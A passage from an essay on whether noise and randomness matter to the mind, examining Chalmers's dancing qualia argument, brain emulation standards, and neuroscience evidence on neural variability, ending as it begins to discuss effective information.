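The four answers about a seeded emulation differ on what organization is, but all rely on the assumption that it matters to the mind. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends that assumption by imagining that someone replaces a person's neurons with silicon and asking what the person could notice. He doesn't discuss random parts, and one step of his argument fails as stated if the neurons are noisy.

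### A switch between neurons and silicon

Suppose two systems could have the same fine-grained organization but different experiences. A person sees an apple as red, and a silicon copy of that person sees it as blue. Chalmers imagines turning the person into the copy by replacing a tenth of the brain at a time. Red and blue are so different that at least one of the ten steps must change the experience noticeably.

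Instead of replacing the neural circuit at that step, we could install the silicon circuit alongside it, with a switch that determines which of the two affects the rest of the brain. Both circuits receive the same signals the whole time, so the spare one stays up to date. Flipping the switch should change the person's experience of the apple from red to blue. Flipping it repeatedly should make the experience alternate between the two colours, which is why this is called the "dancing qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience).

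But the person would not notice. The two circuits do the same thing, so the person's organization "evolves just as it would have if the switch had not been flipped". They would go on talking about the apple as before, and could not have a thought such as "something strange just happened". Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone paying full attention to a colour could miss such a change. He concludes that the two systems probably had the same experience all along.

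Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let’s Dance!* that it contains an equivocation. The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that silicon can have the organization that consciousness requires. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar materials to have that organization.

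### When each circuit makes its own draws

Two noisy circuits can have the same firing probabilities without firing at the same times. Suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.30 on each step, whatever happened earlier, and so does the chip that will replace it. If their noise is independent, the neuron fires alone on 0.30 × 0.70 = 21 percent of steps and the chip fires alone on another 21 percent, so they disagree on 42 percent of steps.

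After a flip, the brain will probably diverge within a few steps from the trajectory it would have followed. In Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex, one extra spike was enough to change the whole network's trajectory. The person might remark on the apple's shape instead of its smell. Their organization then has not evolved as it would have without the flip, at least if evolving in the same way means going through the same states.

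Circuits with memory cause a further problem. Chalmers keeps both circuits connected so that their states match, but independent noise would make them drift apart. Two noisy bits that both start at 0 will differ about half the time after ten steps. Switching control from one bit to the other would then change the value in use with a probability of about 0.5, although the table gives a change a probability of only 0.1. The rest of the brain could respond to such a jump. To avoid it, the switch has to copy the neural circuit's current state into the silicon circuit as it hands over control. This is a small amendment, because Chalmers already requires systems with the same organization to be in corresponding states when they are compared.

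Coupling the two units fixes the rest of the step. Both use the same random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each fires when U is below its firing probability. If both have a firing probability of 0.30, they always agree, and a flip doesn't change the trajectory. If the chip's probability is 0.31, they disagree only when U falls between 0.30 and 0.31.

| Neuron's probability | Chip's probability | Disagreement with independent draws | Disagreement with shared draws |
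|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 42% of steps | Never |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 42.4% of steps | 1% of steps |

No coupling can make the chip and the neuron disagree on fewer than 1 percent of steps, because the chip has to fire on 1 percent more steps than the neuron. If each step lasts a millisecond, one such pair will first disagree after a tenth of a second on average. With a thousand pairs drawing independently, at least one will almost certainly disagree on the first step. So a coupling preserves the trajectory for long only if the probabilities match almost perfectly.

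Sharing random numbers is not enough if the circuits use them differently. If one noisy bit uses the flip mechanism and another uses the coin-toss mechanism, different values of U make them change when both are at 0. They then disagree 20 percent of the time, slightly worse than the 18 percent they would get with independent numbers. An engineer would have to translate the numbers for one of the bits so that both changed together.

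### Equal probabilities without shared draws

The argument may not need a coupling. Suppose the switch copies the circuit's state, and the two circuits have the same table but make their own draws. Every possible continuation is then exactly as probable after a flip as it would have been without one, including those in which the person exclaims that the colour has changed. If random activity would produce that exclamation once in a million trials without a flip, it will also do so once in a million trials with one.

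In the amended step, a flip leaves the probability of every continuation unchanged. A remark made after a flip is therefore no more likely than it would have been without one, so it is not a sign that the person noticed the flip. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off equally often with and without smoke doesn't detect smoke, even if it happens to go off during a fire. An opponent must still accept that an attentive person's experience could change from red to blue without making any judgment about the change more likely.

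The opponent could object that a flip does alter what happens on a particular occasion, which leaves room for a new thought. But switching to a spare circuit made of ordinary neurons, with their own molecular noise, would also change the person's later thoughts, and nobody would take this as evidence that the apple had turned blue. Chalmers makes a similar comparison when he notes that the molecules in a brain change constantly. If such details could alter experience without affecting organization, our own qualia might be dancing all the time.

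The replacement's probabilities must be very close to the original's, because small errors add up and the rest of the brain could in principle react to them. Such a reaction would show only that the two circuits had different organizations, so Chalmers's argument would not apply. A secure pseudo-random generator should not cause a reaction, because any reaction would be a feasible way to tell the generator's output from true randomness.

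This version of the argument helps the seeded emulation. It uses only the probabilities of what the chip sends to the rest of the brain, so it applies even if the chip and the neurons have different organizations under a strict criterion such as bisimulation. Anyone who thinks that replacing molecular noise with a generator would change experience has to accept dancing qualia. But the same reasoning would cover a circuit that looked up its responses in an enormous table, as long as the probabilities were right. Someone who thinks a circuit's internal workings matter to experience will say that the argument proves too much.

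### One source of noise for two circuits

To keep Chalmers's original wording, an engineer would have to connect both circuits to one source of noise. The neurons' own molecules already produce noise, so the engineer would need to suppress that noise and make each synapse release a vesicle only when a device outside the brain sent the right number.

Whether the box changes the brain's organization depends on what counts as part of that organization. If only the neurons' transition probabilities count, the box changes nothing, provided its numbers have the right distribution and are independent of everything else. If the source of the noise also counts, the brain has gained a new component. Flipping the switch would then compare neurons that get their noise from the box with silicon that gets its noise from the same box. The result would not apply to the unmodified brain, because the dispute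 is about whether replacing the molecules with a box changes the organization.

The engineer could instead leave the neural noise alone and have the silicon circuit copy each release as it happens. This would also preserve the trajectory, but the neural circuit would still determine every outcome after the flip, when Chalmers needs it to be irrelevant. The version with equal probabilities and separate draws avoids both difficulties.

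### The argument from background noise

Some critics object that a CSA has only discrete states, while thought may depend on continuous quantities or on chaos. Chalmers replies that mental processes are unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity, because background noise would wash it out. A discrete simulation may not do what the brain does on a given occasion, but it will do something the brain "might have produced had background noise been a little different".

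A coupling makes the first part of this reply precise. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold, and the noise in that voltage follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt. If a simulation's rounding puts the voltage off by 0.001 millivolts, the noise turns that error into an error of at most 0.0004 in the probability of a spike. When the coupling gives the neuron and its simulation the same noise, they disagree on average on at most one step in 2,500.

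The second part sets too low a standard. Suppose a noisy brain has a seizure in one run out of a thousand. An emulation that had a seizure on every run would pass, because it would always do something the brain might have done. A recording of one run would also pass, because the brain could have followed that trajectory. Requiring the noise to be only "a little" different doesn't help, since the brain can amplify the effect of a single vesicle.

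Chalmers's conditionals already exclude the recording, but they allow the emulation with constant seizures, which might respond to every change with the wrong probabilities. A better standard would require trajectories to have about the same probabilities in the emulation as in the brain, even when someone intervenes on the emulation's parts. Chalmers's weaker claim may be enough for his purpose, which was only to show that continuous quantities are no obstacle to artificial intelligence, not to define a faithful copy of a particular brain.

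The argument also doesn't show that an emulation can leave noise out. Suppose a unit fires with probability 0.30 at each step. If the emulation always used the most probable outcome, its version of the unit would never fire. The chance of the original unit staying silent for 100 steps is about 3 in 10^16.

Noise also limits what analog networks can compute. In 1994, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that an idealized neural network can compute things no Turing machine can, if its connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many exact digits. Some philosophers have suggested that cognition has this extra power. But in 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even a very small amount of noise reduces such networks to the power of finite automata. If the noise is a thousandth of a signal's range, one reading can distinguish only about a thousand levels, or roughly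 ten bits. Since biological signals are always noisy, real brains are unlikely to have the extra power.

De Leeuw and colleagues' random machine could exploit an uncomputable probability only because it had a perfect memory in which to count its draws, which a noisy network lacks. *Significance of Neural Noise* (Štukelj, 2020) goes further and rejects the premise that brains compute with continuous signals, partly because that premise seems unable to explain how neuroscientists use the ideas of noise and miscomputation. These arguments limit what a brain can compute, but not which probabilities an emulation has to reproduce.

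### How emulation researchers define success

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also mimics its internal causal dynamics. An emulation may behave differently from the original because of noise or chaos, but its behaviour must be within the range expected of the original under "the same noise or chaos".

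This is stricter than Chalmers's standard because it compares the two systems under the same noise. But the roadmap gives no rule for matching an emulation's random numbers to molecular events in a brain, and transition probabilities don't determine one.

A footnote in the roadmap formally defines simulation and emulation. A system's next state is a fixed function f of its present state and input. A second system simulates the first if the same inputs produce the same outputs within a tolerance, and emulates it if it also has the same f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. The definition has no random term, so noise can enter only as part of the input. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that chaotic systems do not meet this definition, because small differences in their starting states eventually lead to different behaviour, and that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic.

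They therefore suggest a softer standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise. The emulation would then be practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original. Whether it is depends on how long one watches and how many parts there are. For a unit that fires with probability 0.30, the outcome of a single step has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so an error of 0.01 in the probability is far below the noise. Yet over 100,000 draws, the same error produces about 1,000 extra spikes, nearly seven times the standard deviation of the total.

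The roadmap's levels of success run from a list of the brain's parts to the preservation of personal identity. A "functional brain emulation" produces typical activity such as sleep or wakefulness. An "individual brain emulation" produces activity more like that of the original brain than of any other. Even two runs of the same brain would diverge, so this similarity has to be in statistical patterns rather than exact trajectories. Because the standard is comparative, an emulation with slightly wrong release probabilities could meet it, as long as the errors were smaller than the differences between people. Sandberg and Bostrom list producing conscious experience as a further level but do not examine it.

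They also assume that at some scale above single atoms, smaller details stop mattering individually. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected this to happen at the level of spiking neurons, their electrical properties or their chemistry. One participant, John Fiala, thought that capturing random synaptic transmission would probably require chemical detail or finer. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) objects that the roadmap downplays analog computation and noise.

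More recent work has put more weight on data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) does not cover consciousness or the preservation of personality. A short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, defines brain emulation models as programs that replicate a brain's wiring, its activity, the way its connections change, and how behaviour emerges from these. The definition does not mention noise separately, so it leaves open whether "activity" means one recorded trajectory or the probabilities of many trajectories.

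The announcement *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* supports one half of the better standard. It warns that a model's parameters are hard to determine from passive recordings and calls for data from experiments that disturb the brain. It also asks for broader tests of success, including predictions of neural activity and behaviour in a body.

### Lucky runs on unreliable parts

Some computers with random parts will occasionally do exactly what a reliable computer would have done. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether a computer that did this would produce the same experience. He assumes that a suitable program on an ordinary computer would be conscious, and that two computers running it would produce two experiences, even if the experiences were exactly alike.

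His example uses an AND-gate, a component that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. An unreliable version gives the right output with probability 0.99. A program that used such gates 500 times would run without error about once in 150 tries. With a million uses, a perfect run would still be possible, but it would happen only about once in 10^4365 tries.

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of lucky run. In the first, each gate has a reliable core that a chance device can disable but doesn't on this run, so the computer implements the program. In the second, the device disables some cores, but the random outputs happen to be right, so the computer only mimics the program. In the third, the gates have no reliable core and their dispositions are entirely probabilistic. Bostrom imagines making these gates gradually less reliable until their outputs are pure chance. He finds it implausible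 that the experience would vanish at some exact point, and he suggests that its quantity declines smoothly. A computer might produce 0.85 of an experience, with no change in its quality.

These verdicts depend on more than probabilities. Suppose a chance device disables a gate's core 2 percent of the time, and a fair coin then chooses the output. The gate is right with probability 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, the same as a gate without a core. In a perfect run of 1,000 operations, about ten of the first gate's outputs would be right by accident. Bostrom would say that a computer with such gates did not implement the program, while a computer with coreless gates implemented it to some degree. A functionalist who thinks that causal organization consists only of transition probabilities has to treat the two computers alike.

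Bostrom's gates are unreliable relative to a deterministic program, but a brain's noise may be part of the organization that an emulation has to reproduce. A gate that is right with probability 0.99 perfectly implements a probabilistic automaton whose table specifies that probability, even on runs when the gate gives the less likely output. If the mind's program were a noise-free version of the brain's, Bostrom's view would seem to imply that real brains produce less than one full experience, and that an emulation without noise could produce more than the person it copied. He doesn't draw this conclusion, and it counts against treating the mind's program as noise-free when applying his view to brains.

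Bostrom applies the idea to Chalmers's fading qualia argument, in which chips gradually replace the neurons of a person called Joe. If silicon could not support experience, Joe's bright red might fade to a dull pink while he went on insisting that it was bright, and Chalmers thinks a rational person could not be so wrong. Bostrom replies that the quantity of Joe's experience might fall while the red stayed just as bright, so Joe would not be wrong about its quality. This reply removes one argument for Chalmers's principle but does not show that the principle is false. It also seems to work against dancing qualia. If flipping the switch reduced the quantity of an experience from 1 to 0.85 and left the colour unchanged, the person would have nothing to notice.

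## What changes when noise is removed or replaced

Bostrom's gates and Chalmers's switch come from thought experiments, but experimenters can reduce some kinds of variability in real animals, and in computer models they can switch noise off or take it from another source. People often cite such results to show that noise matters, which can mean three things. The first is that variability has a function, so a system without it would do something worse. The second is that the statistics of the variability matter, such as how often a unit fires by chance and whether its neighbours do so at the same time. The third, and strongest, is that the variability has to be truly random, so a deterministic source with the same statistics would not work.

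A deterministic emulation can still vary if it uses a pseudo-random generator, and its programmer can choose the statistics, so only the demand for true randomness counts against every such emulation. Each claim also needs its own experiment. Removing variability tests whether it has a function, and changing its statistics tests whether they matter. Testing whether true randomness matters would require changing the source of the noise while keeping the statistics fixed.

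### A songbird with less variation

A young zebra finch learns its song by imitating an adult. It sings differently each time, hears the result and gradually gets closer to the adult's version. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee looked for the source of this variation. They suspected LMAN, a forebrain area that sends signals into the pathway controlling song. They injected tetrodotoxin, which stops neurons from firing, into LMAN on both sides of the brain in juvenile birds. The birds usually sang again within an hour and a half.

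The injection quickly made the young birds' song much less variable. Across 25 syllables from six birds, the average score for how much a syllable's sound varied between repetitions was 0.46 before the injection and fell by 0.20. Every syllable became less variable, and the order of syllables became more regular. The young birds' song now varied less than that of adults singing to themselves. By the next day the variation had returned.

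A drug that silences cell bodies but spares nerve fibres passing through had a similar effect in two birds. Injections into another area about 1.25 millimetres away had no such effect. The researchers also recorded from 17 LMAN neurons that connect to the song pathway. The average correlation between a neuron's spike trains on different repetitions was 0.054, compared with 0.90 for neurons in the song pathway of adults. *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit* notes that the control works in both directions, since raising LMAN's activity makes the song more variable.

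The injections wore off too soon to show whether losing the variation affects learning, but earlier studies had found that young birds with permanent damage to LMAN end up with a poor song that becomes fixed too early. Such damage also changes synapses elsewhere, so lost variation may be only part of the cause. Very young birds produce only variable song, and according to *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics across age*, inactivating LMAN abolishes this babbling altogether.

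This is good evidence that variability has a function, but it doesn't show that the variability is random. In 13 of the 17 neurons, firing was weakly but significantly related to the song, and Ölveczky and colleagues suggest that LMAN may push the song towards the desired version. They leave open whether the fluctuations come from random vesicle release, irregular inputs or the collective dynamics of the network, which could be deterministic. The study also provides no evidence about what the birds experience.

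A simple learning rule shows why variation could help, and which of its properties the learner relies on. Feng and Du (2026), in *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits*, propose that the brain learns from random changes in its connection strengths together with a broadcast signal of success. In the simplest rule of this kind, each connection strength w_j changes briefly by a small random amount ξ_j, with mean 0 and variance σ². If g_j is the amount by which success R rises per unit of w_j, and the changes are independent, then

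average of ξ_j × [R(w + ξ) − R(w)] ≈ σ²g_j.

The product of a connection's random change and the change in success therefore indicates, on average, which way the connection should change. But if the random changes at connections 1 and 2 have correlation r, the average product for connection 1 is σ²(g_1 + r g_2), so connection 1 is credited with part of connection 2's effect. The rule works with any source of noise that has the right statistics.

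Feng and Du go further and argue that digital circuits lose the ability to explore because they eliminate noise, and that they replace infinite-entropy noise with finite-entropy clock signals. The first claim holds for a digital program without a source of variation, but a programmer can add one, and the learning rule above would work with it. The second is true of a seeded program, but infinite entropy would help the learner only if something in the learning process could respond to the difference between infinite and finite entropy.

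### Rival images and faint stimuli

In binocular rivalry, a different image reaches each eye, and people usually see one image for a few seconds and then the other. The images stay the same while the person's reports change, so rivalry bears more directly on experience than birdsong does.

Two mechanisms could cause the switches. The neurons that represent the visible image may tire until the neurons for the other image overcome them. A deterministic network could alternate in this way. Or each image may correspond to a stable pattern of activity, with noise occasionally pushing the network from one pattern into the other. Rubén Moreno-Bote, John Rinzel and Nava Rubin (2007) built a model of the second kind in *Noise-induced alternations in an attractor network model of perceptual bistability*. The model reproduced the known tendency for switches to become more frequent as the images get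 stronger, but it never switched without noise.

Jan Brascamp and colleagues had already reported evidence for noise in human observers in *The time course of binocular rivalry reveals a fundamental role of noise* (2006). Between periods of seeing one image, people go through transitions in which parts of both are visible. Sometimes the fading image then recovers without the other having taken over. Models based only on tiring and mutual suppression couldn't explain these reversals or the long transitions. Brascamp and colleagues concluded that noise is often stronger than the deterministic influences.

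Noise alone doesn't fit the data either. If switches came only from noise, a switch would be equally likely at every moment, and the standard deviation of the viewing periods would equal their mean. The observed standard deviation is about half the mean. In 2009 Asya Shpiro, Moreno-Bote and colleagues compared several models and found that tiring and noise had to be roughly in balance to match both the length and the variability of the periods.

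The amount of noise would matter a great deal. In the standard theory of noise-driven escape from a stable state, the average wait is

T ≈ C e^(H/D),

where H is the height of the barrier between the states, D is the intensity of the noise and C is a constant. If H is five times D, reducing D by 10 percent makes the average wait about 74 percent longer, and halving it makes the wait about 150 times longer. An emulation of such a network that left out the noise might see one image indefinitely. One with slightly weak noise would see both, but at the wrong pace. These are differences in what the emulated person would report seeing, and they depend on the noise's statistics. They don't show that rivalry is useful, or that true randomness causes it. Nobody has removed the noise from a human visual system, so the predictions about removal come from models.

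Faint stimuli also produce variable reports. Bram van Vugt and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, recorded from visual and frontal areas in monkeys trained to indicate whether they had seen a weak stimulus. The same stimulus sometimes produced strong, lasting activity in frontal cortex, and the monkeys then tended to report it. On other trials the signal faded at one of several stages on the way there. Signals produced by electrically stimulating the primary visual cortex sometimes failed in similar ways.

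Some of this variation was predictable from signs of the brain's state before the stimulus appeared, which were related to the monkey's sensitivity and its willingness to report. Much of the apparent noise in such an experiment may therefore be unmeasured input, which an emulation would have to reproduce through the emulated brain's own activity. Van Vugt and colleagues take the monkeys' reports, which are behaviour, as a sign of conscious perception, though the link between report and experience is easier to defend for people.

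Noise can also be useful in a system with a threshold. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 1.2, and the input includes bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A signal of 0.6 makes it fire about 12 percent of the time and a signal of 1.0 about 34 percent, so the firing rate can be used to tell which signal is stronger. Without noise, the neuron would stay silent for both. This effect, called stochastic resonance, requires a suitable amount of noise and would work equally well with pseudo-random numbers.

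### A network that samples interpretations

Some neuroscientists think variability has a much larger role. Sensory evidence often fits several interpretations, and the brain may represent their probabilities by moving between them at random, spending more time on the more likely ones. Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011) showed in *Neural Dynamics as Sampling* how spiking neurons could do this.

Suppose a network is interpreting a drawing that could be a duck or a rabbit. Neuron A is active when the network settles on the duck, and neuron B when it settles on the rabbit. The network should be in the state "A only" 60 percent of the time, "B only" 30 percent, and "both" and "neither" 5 percent each. In a simplified version, one neuron updates at a time. It calculates the probability that it should be active, given whether the other neuron is active. If B is inactive, the probability for A is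 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05), or about 0.92. If B is active, it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14. A then draws a random number and becomes active with that probability, and B does the same in its turn. Over many updates, the network spends the intended share of its time in each state.

The neurons can do this with ordinary connections. For a large class of distributions, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, the required probability is

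P(neuron k active) = 1/(1 + e^(−u_k)), with u_k = b_k + Σ W_kj z_j.

Here z_j is 1 if neuron j is active and 0 if it is silent, W_kj is the strength of the connection from j to k, and b_k is neuron k's own tendency to fire. Neuron k only has to add up its inputs. In the example, A and B inhibit each other, with a connection strength of about −4.3.

Real spikes are short, but their effects on other neurons last longer. Buesing and colleagues therefore count a neuron as active for τ time steps after a spike. If it fires with probability f at each opportunity, it rests for (1 − f)/f steps on average between active periods. They set f = 1/(1 + τe^(−u)), which makes the average rest τe^(−u) steps. The ratio of active to resting time is then e^u, as the formula for P requires. They proved that a network of such neurons reaches the intended distribution from any starting state. No such proof exists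 for neurons with a more realistic recovery after each spike, but the errors in their simulations were small.

To include evidence, researchers fix the neurons that represent it at their observed values. The other neurons then sample interpretations according to how probable each is given that evidence, and a neuron's average firing rate indicates how probable its variable is. Buesing and colleagues also applied the method to rivalry. When they gave a simulated network an input with two conflicting orientations, the probability distribution had two peaks, and the network's state moved between them.

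Switching off the noise means that each neuron always takes its more probable value. In the duck-rabbit network, this has the following results.

| Starting state | Share of time with noise | What happens without noise |
|---|---|---|
| A only (duck) | 60% | Stays there |
| B only (rabbit) | 30% | Stays there |
| Both | 5% | Moves to duck or rabbit, depending on which neuron updates first |
| Neither | 5% | Moves to duck or rabbit, depending on which neuron updates first |

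Without noise, a network that starts with the rabbit keeps it forever, although the duck is twice as probable. Its activity no longer indicates that there was a second interpretation. The proof also fails, because it requires that the network can reach any state from any other. In this model, noise is part of how the computation works. *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks* (Pecevski, Buesing and Maass, 2011) describes features such as trial-to-trial variability as "necessary ingredients of the underlying computational organization".

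A drawback of sampling is the time it takes. Estimating a probability of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 24 independent samples, or about half a second if each lasts 20 milliseconds. Legenstein and Maass (2014), in *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference*, therefore use a group of neurons for each variable, which lets a network follow probabilities that change quickly. That brains sample at all remains a hypothesis, and in rival models neurons represent probabilities without sampling.

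### Deterministic networks as a source of noise

If sampling requires variability, could another deterministic network supply it? *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* (Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues, 2019) tested this with sampling units that each followed a fixed rule, becoming active when their total input, including noise, exceeded a threshold. The study compared noise that was private to each unit, noise from a limited pool of independent random sources, and the activity of a separate network whose units also followed fixed thresholds.

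The limited pool worked badly because units had to share sources. In one test, each unit received 200 inputs from a pool of 222, so two units had about 180 in common. Their noise was strongly correlated, and the network spent the wrong amount of time in its states even in long runs. When a deterministic network of the same size replaced the pool, the error was comparable to the error with private noise.

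Connected neurons can provide more independent noise than independent sources do. The correlation between two units' inputs has one part that comes from sharing sources and another that comes from correlations between the sources. The first part is positive. In a network dominated by inhibition, a rise in overall activity quickly suppresses itself, which makes the second part negative, so the two nearly cancel. The method fails when the noise network is too densely connected, because its activity then settles into a fixed state.

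Correlated noise did the most damage in tasks where many states were about equally probable, and little where a few states dominated. Jordan and colleagues also warn that a network trained with one kind of noise will perform poorly with differently correlated noise. An emulation copies a brain whose connections developed alongside its own noise, so a noise generator that would work for a new network could still be wrong for that brain.

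The version with simple on-off units still had some randomness, because the computer drew the units' update times from a random distribution. The researchers got similar results with spiking neurons, whose inputs determine when they spike.

Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2018), in *Stochasticity from function*, simulated 100 networks of six deterministic spiking neurons, with no separate noise network. Each network had its own distribution to learn and received spikes from the others as noise. These spikes are more regular than ideal noise, which makes a neuron respond too sharply to its input. Learning corrected this by adjusting the connection strengths.

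To measure the remaining error they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_net(z) ln[p_net(z)/p_target(z)],

where the sum runs over all network states z. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most √(D/2). The researchers also ran a smaller version on BrainScaleS, a computer chip with analog neurons.

| Networks | Source of variability | Median divergence | Largest possible total variation distance |
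|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated networks of six neurons | Each other's spikes | 0.00106 | 0.023 |
| The same, without connections between networks | Independent random spikes | 0.00105 | 0.023 |
| 15 networks of four neurons on the chip | Each other's spikes | 0.0399 | 0.14 |
| The same, without connections between networks | Independent random spikes | 0.0249 | 0.11 |

In the simulation, the typical network's probability for any set of states was within 2.3 percentage points of its target, and networks with explicit noise did no better. The gap was larger on the chip, partly because some neurons in the ensemble were faulty. Four larger networks learned to recognize handwritten characters with a median accuracy of 91.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for standard models with explicit noise. Given only part of a letter that could have been a B or an R, a network alternated between the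 two.

This is strong evidence that sampling doesn't need a dedicated source of chance. It is weaker evidence about true randomness, because no simulation in either study used truly random numbers, and even the explicit noise in the comparison simulations was pseudo-random. The chip has some electrical noise, so the simulations are a cleaner test of a fully deterministic system.

The divergence also compares only how much time the networks spend in each state. By that measure, the noisy bit matches a unit that flips half the time, because both are at 0 and 1 equally often, even though the noisy bit keeps its value for ten steps on average and the other unit for only two. Two networks could likewise have the same probabilities of duck and rabbit but switch between them at very different rates, so an emulation has to match the transition probabilities as well.

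### Feature or cost

On one view, noise is mostly a drawback that the brain tolerates because its space and energy are limited. It has to fit billions of cells into a small volume, and small cells are noisy. Halving the noise from a set of ion channels takes four times as many channels, and the pumps that restore the cell's ions after each spike then use more energy. Beyond some point, greater reliability isn't worth the added resources. This view implies that the brain would perform better with less noise if this took no extra space or energy.

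Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Noise in Cognition* that noise is central to how people think. They first try to show that it arises in the thinking itself. In one study they discuss, people combined several visual cues to make a decision and saw the same trials more than once. About two thirds of the noise in their behaviour came from random variation in how they combined the cues. People also reverse about a quarter of their choices between similar gambles when asked again, even though the gambles are described in plain numbers that are easy to perceive. When one gamble is better in every respect, people are inconsistent only about 2 to 5 percent of the time. Slips of the finger would affect both kinds of choice equally, so they can't explain the difference.

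Their other evidence is the pattern of the variation. In one experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds for 1,000 trials. Very large changes from one interval to the next were more common than they would be if the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, and they tended to come in clusters. The intervals were also related to others produced much earlier.

Sanborn and colleagues explain this pattern with a sampling method in which several searches run at once. Each search usually changes its current hypothesis only slightly, so successive answers are related. Occasionally two searches swap places, which causes a large jump. A simulation of this method reproduced all three features of the timing data, although its large jumps may be less extreme than people's. The method also predicted most participants' behaviour in a price-forecasting task better than models without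 sampling did.

This evidence concerns the function and statistics of the variation. In the model, the relations between successive answers come from the search procedure, which can run on ordinary pseudo-random numbers. Other processes could produce similar patterns. For example, slow drifts in attention and alertness would also relate answers that are far apart. Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet applied their model to the cue-combination experiments, which provide some of the best evidence that noise arises in the thinking itself.

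The two views are largely compatible. Noise could have begun as a side effect of small components and later become useful, and a brain could use some of it while averaging away the rest. But the views predict different effects of removing noise. If noise only interferes, a brain without it should do at least as well at everything. If the brain uses noise to sample interpretations, removing it should leave the brain stuck on one interpretation and overconfident. One measurement might not settle the question. For example, silencing LMAN in a juvenile songbird makes its song more regular the same day, but permanent damage to that area leaves the bird with a worse song as an adult.

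### When an agent gains by randomizing

Standard decision theory gives little reason to act at random. If one option has an expected value of 10 and another of 4, choosing the first with probability 0.7 gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, which is worse than always choosing it. Randomizing can match the best option only when two or more options tie for best. In *Why Be Random?* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Icard finds two better reasons to act at random.

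The first draws on game theory, the design of experiments and machine learning. Randomizing can protect an agent when a predictable choice might turn out badly. For example, a goalkeeper can anticipate a footballer who always shoots to the left, but not one who picks a side at random with equal odds. The footballer could use a pseudo-random sequence instead, as long as the goalkeeper can't work out the seed.

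Icard's second reason is about memory. He argues that access to a random device provably helps some agents whose memory is finite. A well-known puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein shows how. A driver passes two identical exits and can't remember at the second whether there has already been one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver with a fixed rule either always leaves, for 0, or always continues, for 1. If the driver continues with probability q at each exit, the expected value is

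4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it is about 1.33, better than either fixed rule.

A pseudo-random generator is a strange tool for this driver, because its internal state is a form of memory. If the driver could carry even one bit that changed after each exit, they could continue at the first exit, leave at the second, and collect 4. So an agent that has to keep the generator in its own limited memory would often do better to use the space for something else. Physical noise has the advantage that the agent doesn't have to store anything to produce it. An emulated driver keeps this advantage, because the computer stores the generator's state outside the emulated brain, and the driver can use the numbers as if they came from a die.

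Turing had noticed a similar benefit. He imagined looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only one is 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while picking at random takes about 150 tries on average. But someone who picks at random doesn't have to remember which numbers they have tried. He added that a systematic search may first have to go through a huge block of numbers with no solution.

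Palmer and O'Shea cite this example in their case for a brain that uses quantum noise. They suggest that thinking alternates between a noisy, low-energy mode that jumps to new ideas and a reliable, high-energy mode that checks them. A mathematician might randomly think of the geometry of circles, get nowhere with it, and then jump to even numbers and find a proof. The jumps would work with any source of variation that reached enough different ideas. They argue for quantum noise in particular partly because it is always present and takes no energy to produce, whereas a chaotic system needs energy to run. That is a good reason for brains to have evolved to use it, but a computer that uses energy to generate random numbers can still make the same jumps. The networks of Dold and colleagues also avoid most of the extra energy use, since every neuron that supplies noise also serves other functions.

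They also appeal to Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They think people's grasp of this theorem suggests that human thought isn't entirely algorithmic, and that quantum noise could explain why, because no finite algorithm seems able to represent its fluctuations. But de Leeuw and colleagues proved that a source of fair coin tosses doesn't let a machine reliably list any set that a deterministic machine can't. An unpredictable sequence of ideas might help a mathematician find a proof, but the randomness wouldn't make the proof correct.

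## Theories that count noise as a loss of causal power

Randomness helps Icard's forgetful driver, and a sampling network cannot do its job without it. Some theories of causation and consciousness instead treat noise as a loss of causal power. They hold that a state has causal power to the extent that it makes a definite difference to what happens next, and noise makes that difference less definite. A deterministic emulation might then have more causal power than the noisy brain it copies, or have it at a different level of description.

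### Effective information

Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced effective information in 2003 to measure how strongly one part of a brain affects another. Applied to a whole system, it works like a controlled experiment. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records the next state each time. Effective information, or EI, is the number of bits that the next state reveals about the setting:

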